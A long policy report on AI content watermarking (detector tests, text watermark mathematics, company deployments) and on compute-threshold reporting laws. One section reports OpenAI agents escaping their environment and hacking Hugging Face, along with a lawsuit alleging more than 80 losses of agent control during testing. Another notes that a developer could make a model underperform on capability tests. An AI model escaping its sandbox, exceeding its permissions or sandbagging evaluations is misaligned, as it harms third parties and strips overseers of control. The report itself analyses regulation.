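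Seven of the thirteen companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Across 243 tests, only one company's detector correctly identified all the images made by the company's own tool. The other five companies' detectors did not, even though those companies, unlike any outsider, knew exactly which mark to look for.

Indicator called the seven missing detectors a "seeming contravention" of the law. In the EU, the companies could still point to the grace period for older systems. California had no such period, and its law specifically requires a free public detector, so the case against them looks stronger there. But traffic estimates from outside firms can be wrong, so a company estimated to be just above the threshold could dispute whether the law applied to it.

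The test also shows why watermarks and their detectors should be counted separately. If a company embeds a good watermark but keeps the detector to itself, its own platform can find the mark but a newspaper cannot. In July, Meta described its detector for Meta AI images as a research demo, so its watermark had reached ordinary users well before a finished detector.

### The December deadline

The EU's grace period ended on 2 December 2026. Providers of older systems now face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky explains. An image app with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could pay up to €3 billion.

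On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against this. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The EU did not rely on marking for this harm. The Center for Data Innovation had argued in 2024 that a watermark does not help the victim of a fake nude, because the picture causes distress even if everyone knows it is fake.

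Companies made most of their visible changes before December. OpenAI added audio marks two days before the August deadline and announced its text watermark in October. Indicator found that some companies committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect. This is fairly good evidence that the laws caused some adoption that voluntary promises had not, though most of the large image generators had started marking earlier.

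Enforcement has barely begun. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to complete its set-up. It can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the business news outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for AI supervision.

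As of 5 December, no European authority appears to have fined anyone for failing to mark AI content, and California does not appear to have penalised any of the companies without a detector. China's internet regulator targeted missing labels, among other things, in a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, before its new measures took effect.

European regulators could check the large providers fairly easily, because these companies have offices in the EU and publish descriptions of their marks. Most of the unmarked pictures in the Maastricht study came from smaller apps. Of the 40 systems the team selected through Google and the App Store, only three had a provider in an EU country. A Polish regulator may find it easier to ask Apple to remove an app than to fine its maker in Vietnam or New Zealand.

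## Watermarks in AI-written text

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers text as well as pictures and sound, but text is much harder to mark. A photograph has millions of pixels that a program can change slightly without anyone noticing, while an email may have only 150 words. Signed metadata doesn't help much because it is attached to a file, and it is lost when people copy the text and paste it elsewhere, as they often do. AI companies have therefore put the mark in the choice of words.

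### How a secret key replaces chance

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. The examples below treat every token as a whole word. At each step the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "After the walk, the dog was", and the model gives "tired" a probability of 50%, "sleepy" 30% and "hungry" 20%. If a user asks twice, the program may write "tired" the first time and "hungry" the second, and either word fits.

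A watermarking program draws each word using numbers that it computes from a secret key and the few words before it. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recompute them from the finished text and check whether they favoured the words that appear in it. This check doesn't require the prompt or the model.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a rule of this kind in 2022. The keyed function gives each candidate word *i* a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. If *p*ᵢ is the word's probability, the program chooses the word with the largest value of

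*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ).

| Candidate | Probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tired | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| sleepy | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| hungry | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

Here the program writes "sleepy". The keyed numbers change with the preceding words, and overall the program would choose "tired" half the time, just as it would without a watermark. In general, word *i* scores below *x* whenever *r*ᵢ is below *x*^(*p*ᵢ), which happens with probability *x*^(*p*ᵢ), so the probability density of its score at *x* is *p*ᵢ*x*^(*p*ᵢ − 1). The chance that all the other words score lower is *x*^(1 − *p*ᵢ), because their probabilities add up to 1 − *p*ᵢ. The product of this chance and the density is *p*ᵢ for every *x* between 0 and 1, so word *i* has the highest score with probability *p*ᵢ.

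The detector computes *r* for each word in a passage. The average *r* is 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text, because words with a large *r* were more likely to be chosen. For a chosen word of probability *p*, the average is 1/(1 + *p*), which is 0.91 for a word that had a 10% chance and 0.67 for one that had a 50% chance. For a word that was certain to appear, it is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text.

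Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a different method in 2023. Their program uses the key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", and makes green words somewhat more likely. If "sleepy" and "hungry" are green and the program doubles their weight, the chance of a green word rises from 50% to 67%. This changes what the model tends to write. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, in which the French AI company describes its own watermark, contrasts such methods with "distortion-free" ones like Aaronson's, which don't change the probabilities.

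The green-list test is easy to do by hand. If half of all words are green, an unmarked passage of *n* words should contain about *n*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √(*n*/4). A passage of 200 words should have about 100. If the detector finds 130, the result is

*z* = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2,

or 4.2 standard deviations above the average. Unmarked text would score this high by luck about once in 100,000 passages.

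SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word by a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so the same word can enter more than once. In each round, the keyed function gives every word a 0 or a 1, a word with 1 beats a word with 0, and a coin toss settles ties. Suppose the candidates are "tired", "sleepy", "tired" and "hungry". If only "sleepy" and "hungry" get a 1 in the first round, each beats a "tired". If "sleepy" then gets a 1 and "hungry" a 0, the program writes "sleepy", which had a 1 in both rounds. The detector averages these digits over the passage, and the result is near 0.5 for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text.

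### Short and predictable passages

All these methods need a long text in which there were real choices between words. In the green-list test, *z* grows with the square root of the length. A 40-word passage with 65% green words, the same share as in the 200-word passage, has a *z* of only 1.9, and about one in 30 unmarked passages would score as high.

Predictable text is hard to watermark at any length. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the *Principia*. Only "Mathematica" can come next, so the key cannot affect the choice of word. Most computer code has the same limitation because a different term could break the program, though the comments that programmers write for each other can still carry a watermark. A long list of dates or a page of arithmetic may therefore carry almost no mark, even if a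 model wrote all of it.

This limit is hard to engineer away. A company could strengthen the mark by making the model choose unlikely words more often, but the model would then get facts wrong and write code that fails.

### The watermark OpenAI kept back

OpenAI tried another kind of detector before it released any text watermark. Its AI text classifier looked for signs of AI in the writing itself and needed no key. OpenAI withdrew it in 2023 because it was not accurate enough, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

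The company's watermark appeared to work far better. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI scraps ChatGPT watermarking plans* quotes internal documents that the Wall Street Journal had reported on in August 2024. The documents called the watermark "99.9% effective" and described it as resistant to simple paraphrasing. The 99.9% figure is hard to interpret without the length of the passages and the false-positive rate, since any detector can catch nearly all marked text if it flags enough unmarked text too.

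OpenAI had conducted two surveys about the idea in April 2023, according to the Journal's account, quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI. In one, people around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

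Search Engine Journal reports that almost 30% would use the service less if OpenAI introduced watermarking, but it leaves out the condition about a rival. Without that condition, the result sounds like a dislike of watermarks in general, whereas OpenAI's question was closer to whether people would switch to a competitor. Willison pointed out that a determined cheat could use another company's model, so OpenAI would lose customers by adding a watermark without stopping the cheating.

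OpenAI gave other reasons for not releasing the watermark when it confirmed in August 2024 that it existed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), the company said that getting round the watermark was "trivial" for someone determined to do so. It worried that detection could unfairly affect groups such as non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. It also said that even a low false-positive rate produces many errors across a large volume of text.

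Watermarks could hurt non-native speakers even if detectors never produced false positives. Suppose a Brazilian student writes an essay in clumsy English and asks ChatGPT to make it fluent. A teacher whose detector correctly finds the watermark may wrongly conclude that the student didn't do the work.

These reasons seem honest to me, but they were also convenient for a company that expected to lose users. OpenAI did not release the watermark, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (July 2025) still listed it as research-only.

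The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* reports that Google had meanwhile added its SynthID watermark to text from the Gemini app and website and released the method for anyone to use. To test whether users would notice, Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for ordinary answers. It found no statistically significant difference.

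No law required Google to do this. Its experience also slightly weakens the case that OpenAI's users would have left in large numbers. The ratings show that people didn't dislike the watermarked answers, but many of them probably didn't know about the watermark, while OpenAI's survey asked about one that people knew about.

### Claude and textGrain

The EU's marking duty removed much of the commercial objection to watermarking, because it also applied to OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic announced a text watermark before OpenAI did. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) traces the announcement to a help page published on 10 August 2026, eight days after the duty took effect. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own design, textGrain.

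| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mark applies | Worldwide | EU, for eligible users on all plans |
| Products | Claude's apps, coding tool and other services | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |
| Developers who build on the models | Marked by default, including through cloud partners | Off by default; customers worldwide can switch it on for select models |
| Who can use the text detector | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and some businesses | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |

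Anthropic said it was marking text everywhere because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". OpenAI evidently thought it could separate its EU users from the rest, and Rijo quotes it as wanting "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". But text crosses borders easily, so a reader in Paris gets no mark on an article that someone in New York wrote with ChatGPT, and an email sent from Paris to New York may carry one.

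The difference for developers may matter more than the difference between regions. Many companies use these models in their own chatbots, marketing tools and writing assistants, and OpenAI leaves each of them to decide whether to mark the text. This fits the final EU code of practice, which only encourages model developers to build marks in. But a small company using OpenAI's models has to know about the duty to mark text and find the setting, while Claude marks the text by default.

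Anthropic extended the watermark to older models as the EU's grace period ran out. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, some released long before August. The watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models under some developer settings.

Wider coverage brought more criticism. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), the law professor Lilian Edwards describes protests on Reddit, from small businesses, and from novelists who feared that a detector linking their books to AI would damage their reputations. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026), Stan objects that Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a publisher can print a wholly AI-written article without a visible label.

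Anthropic replied that a watermark can exist only in words that Claude chooses. If Claude corrects six commas and two verbs in a letter, there is very little to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the mark will be there even though a person wrote the original. Edwards adds that the exemption for standard editing allows providers to leave such text unmarked but doesn't require them to. Her legal reading seems right, but it won't reassure a novelist whose publisher treats any detected mark as proof of AI authorship.

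In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, published on Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argued that users were right to be angry but had picked the wrong target. He said the law addresses a threat that never really materialised and mostly burdens people who use AI properly. The second claim is more persuasive than the first because, as with labelled images, the marked texts will come disproportionately from honest users.

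### Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Meta and Mistral had each published a text watermark by December 2026. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's and reports that it does not slow the model down. Both Meta's watermark and Mistral's, called Keyrings, build on "Gumbel-max sampling", a mathematically equivalent form of Aaronson's rule. Mistral announced Keyrings on 2 December, the day the EU's grace period ended. A company can publish a method without using it in its chatbot, and it is unclear how much of either company's text carried a watermark by then.

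Mistral's design deals with a side effect of distortion-free marks. With a single key, the same preceding words always lead to the same choice of next word, so people who ask the same question get answers that are too similar. Keyrings holds several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request. The answers vary more, but the detector has to allow for every set the program might have used.

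Mistral reports that Keyrings detected 91% to 95% of marked passages of 256 tokens at a false-positive target of 0.1%, ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal under comparable conditions. OpenAI had reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company found its own watermark to be at least as good as its rivals', and no neutral comparison seems to have established which is best.

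It is also unclear whether the main Chinese developers hide a statistical mark in their text. China's rules only encourage watermarks, so a company that serves mainly Chinese customers has little legal reason to add one. Article 50 does apply to Chinese companies that offer chatbots in the EU. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so, as with images, their developers can't ensure that people who run the models on their own computers keep the mark.

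Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed text watermarks, and EU law requires providers to mark text. The watermarks probably don't yet cover most of what the large companies' models write, because OpenAI adds them by default only in the EU, and developers who use its programming interface have to switch them on.

### What OpenAI's test results mean

The 80% detection rate that Rijo reports for textGrain is for psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The rate was about 95% for passages twice as long, with the same false-positive target of 1%. OpenAI said that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, as one would expect of text that allows few choices of wording. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

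A conscientious person who uses ChatGPT for a first draft may well change more than a quarter of the words, which can be enough to remove the watermark. The watermark will therefore often be missing from the texts that people have worked on hardest. This may be acceptable, and arguably desirable, if the aim is to flag text that nobody has revised, but it is much less acceptable if the aim is to detect any use of AI.

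In the example at the start of this report, 1,000 of 10,000 student essays carried the watermark. With an 80% detection rate, about one flag in ten was wrong. If all 1,000 students had changed a quarter of their words, and the 17% detection rate applied, the detector would flag 170 marked essays and 90 unmarked ones. More than a third of the flags would be wrong, and 830 marked essays would go undetected.

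The same detector is quite good at a different task. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the essays carry the mark and doesn't care which ones. If *s* is the share flagged, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the estimate is

(*s* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

The detector would flag 890 of the 10,000 essays if none had been edited, so the estimate is (0.089 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or exactly 10%. The errors on individual essays cancel out as long as the researcher knows the two rates. Editing makes this harder because it makes *d* uncertain, but nobody is accused if the estimate is wrong.

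### A mark that few people can check

Article 50 requires AI-generated text to be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", and Edwards describes the purpose as alerting people that text may be either. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets ordinary readers check this. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, but *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists only photos, video and audio as content it can examine.

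OpenAI says it restricts its detector because the tool could miss watermarks or give false positives, and the test results support this. A parent who checks a 100-word paragraph learns almost nothing from a negative result, and a teacher may punish an innocent student because of a false positive. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, notes that even a correct result would not show who wrote a text or how much a person had edited it. Another argument for restricting access is security, because people who want to defeat the watermark could use a public detector to test their attempts. The EU code encourages companies to protect their detectors, for example by limiting how often someone can use them.

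Aaronson, who has since left OpenAI, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*). *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" because a company can comply fully without the reader learning anything.

The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* notes that the law leaves visible labels largely to whoever publishes the text, which partly answers Ball. But the duty to label covers only some text on matters of public interest, so a product review, a cover letter or a message on a dating site has only the hidden signal.

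Another weakness of the argument from false accusations is that people can already buy detectors that need no key. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four of them on a large collection of human and AI writing. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse in this test, and its performance largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words. It was the only one that kept false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. A teacher who can't use OpenAI's detector will probably use one of these instead, and may not pick the best. Keeping the watermark detector private therefore prevents only the false accusations it would have caused.

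Still, I think the companies are right not to offer a yes-or-no checker for short texts. They could let anyone submit a longer passage and show the chance that unmarked text would score as high, along with a warning about editing. That would help an editor who has received a suspicious 2,000-word article, without encouraging anyone to judge a single paragraph. Edwards says California will require large companies to offer a free detector for text, but the law covers only images, audio and video.

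Restricted access serves some of the law's purposes. A fact-checker investigating a network of fake news sites can apply to both companies for access, and so can a researcher measuring how much of the web AI has written. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations also includes schools, and much of the worry about AI-written text is about students. But approval takes time, and a rumour before an election may do its damage within hours, before a fact-checker gets access.

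Edwards is more worried about what happens once watermarks become easy to check. Citing a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, she writes that no major platform had yet begun to filter content by its watermark, but she expects platforms to start. A platform that hid or demoted watermarked text would penalise a student who used AI to correct her English as well as a spammer, and they might never find out why.

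Anyone who does get access still faces several separate detectors. A detector using Claude's key can't identify text from Gemini or ChatGPT, so a negative result means only that it did not find Claude's mark. The EU code's February 2027 deadline for making detectors work together should help, but false positives add up across detectors for text as they do for images. A shared checker would need a stricter threshold to limit false positives, and would then miss more of the short passages that are already hard to detect.

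## Reporting rules based on training compute

Watermarks and labels apply to what a model produces, but some governments also want to know about a powerful model earlier, ideally during training. Officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so several laws rely on the amount of computation used in training, which the developer can calculate in advance. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Legal duties begin when the total exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold.

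Developers choose a model's size and the amount of training text before training starts, so they can calculate the total computation months ahead. Training with a lot of computation is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. When governments began writing these rules in 2023, the models trained with the most computation were usually the most capable. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had shown that language models get steadily better at predicting text as training computation grows.

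### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, which adds 4.

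Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one of 10^26.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *N* in the formula should count only the parameters in use. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion per token, counting all of them would overstate the computation twentyfold.

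A developer can also estimate training compute from the chips it uses. Suppose it runs 20,000 chips for 60 days, each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and the training program achieves 40% of that. The total is about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A cloud company that rents out the chips could make a similar estimate without knowing anything about the model, so a regulator could use it to check the developer's figure.

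The same chips would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, so hardly anyone would cross the American threshold by accident.

### The American duty and its end

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry.

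Some reporting did take place. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel leading developers to report, and FedScoop describes a pilot survey by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security that year. The bureau concluded that the information would be "vital" for judging whether models were safe and could withstand cyberattacks. It does not seem to have published the answers or named the companies that gave them. No company had publicly announced a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by then, so the reports may have dealt more with plans and data centres than with finished models.

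In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make the reports routine, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Companies would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), says the reports would have included the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

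President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The bureau had not finalized the rule, and more than a year later FR Tracker, a site that follows federal regulations, still listed it as proposed.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a separate rule for cloud companies. Without it, a foreign developer could rent American chips remotely and train a large model without the US government knowing. The rule would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. The revocation of Biden's order removed the legal basis only for the duty to report training runs. The identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so they could still have gone ahead. They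 probably stalled for other reasons, such as the burden on cloud companies.

Federal compute reporting never got much further than a pilot, and it ended before anyone outside government could judge whether the reports were useful.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. The provider must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

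The threshold only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite the amount of computation used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do or how many people use it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Guidelines from July 2025 accept an estimate of training compute based on either the model's size or the chips used to train it.

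The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list, made any individual notification public, or fined anyone for failing to notify. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every company with a model above the threshold has notified it. The research group Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2025 that more than 30 models exceeded the threshold, but such estimates rely on guesses about companies that keep their training compute secret.

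### California and New York add revenue

American states adopted the 10^26 threshold after the federal government dropped it. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that combined the threshold with a cost of $100 million. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but imposes much lighter duties.

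| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Additional test | None, but the Commission can add or exempt models | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | The same as California's |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
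| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both state laws regulate "frontier developers". In California, according to National Law Review, the term covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. The law firm Orrick notes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by counting only the first stage.

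Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, those that meet the revenue test must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set a standard for the framework, so a company with a weak one can comply by describing it accurately.

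California's SB 53 uses its compute threshold only to determine which companies have to publish documents and report incidents. Unlike the federal rule, it does not require a company to tell the state that a training run has crossed the threshold. Large developers do have to send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but *SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* exempts these summaries and the incident reports from the public records law. A company may therefore have filed several without the public knowing.

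New York legislators weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. The law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the original version, which combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators replaced the test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

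If a laboratory with rich investors spends $300 million on training and sells nothing, it would count as large under a test based on cost but not under one based on revenue, unless an affiliated company has enough revenue. But a revenue test is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish transparency reports before they release new frontier models, and large developers will also have to follow their own published frameworks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

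### A hack that California's law did not cover

California's attorney general can seek the penalties, as Steptoe explains in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public, though the state had an occasion to consider one after OpenAI agents escaped the company's environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither.

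A lower compute threshold would have covered more companies, but it wouldn't have fixed the problem, because they still wouldn't have had to report a hack in which nobody got hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier one. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

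California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then withheld details from investigators. If the allegations are true, the state learned about most of these incidents from a later investigation, not from the reporting system it had set up the year before. Two days after the suit, the governor's office announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

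### Capable models below the threshold

The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still catching older, less efficient ones. It cites a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would need about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency in language models was doubling about every eight months, which would lower the figure to about 4 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold.

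Thresholds based on training compute also miss computation spent after training. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. This can make it much better at mathematics or hacking without adding to its training total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses this and other techniques that let a developer stay below a threshold, such as building on a model that someone else has already trained. Reinforcement learning is less of a gap, at least in California, because the law there counts it toward the training total.

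The best evidence for the objection came in December 2026 from Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, whose early work had helped make computation look like a good measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. He also wrote that public estimates of their computation had typically been too high. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) made the 10^26 figure its headline finding. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quoted Kaplan as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and noted Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

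The word "most" allows for exceptions, and another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for most of the models it released in 2026. A rival that matched those models without ever crossing the threshold would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

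Anthropic had not expected this. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Its total compute spending did grow, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. At the rough price used above, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Most of the money evidently goes to other things, such as research experiments and answering customers, which a threshold for single models does not measure.

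### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds* concedes that the measure is imperfect, but argues that lawmakers use it because it lets them easily identify potentially dangerous models in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial filter that should direct regulators' attention to certain models, with closer tests determining how dangerous those models are. The alternatives also have problems. Capability tests, for instance, require a finished or nearly finished model, and a developer could make its model do worse on them.

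This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models. If a regulator looks at an inefficient model and finds nothing wrong, the review has only created some paperwork. It is a much weaker answer to Kaplan's figures, because later tests cannot catch a dangerous model that the filter never selected. The EU's lower threshold does better here, and the Commission can also designate models below it, which gives it a second chance to catch them.

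The other argument for compute thresholds is that governments can revise them. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass into law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main open questions.

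Lowering the threshold will meet resistance. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern is reasonable if computation is the only test, because chips get cheaper every year and ordinary start-ups will be able to afford training runs that large. A revenue test would protect most of them, but like any exemption for small companies, it would also protect a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

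Some proposals would measure computation across the whole company instead. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they divide all their computation between serving customers, developing more capable models, safety research and other uses, and want an independent auditor to check the figures. This would help identify a company that advances through thousands of small experiments. But the figures would reveal little about any particular model, and the auditor would need much better access than outsiders have now.

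AI companies have also proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories could agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects gains in training efficiency. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so it would miss much of what makes a recent model good at writing code or solving scientific problems.

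### Access before release

An executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Just Security notes that the order describes the arrangement as voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. It argues that the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress.

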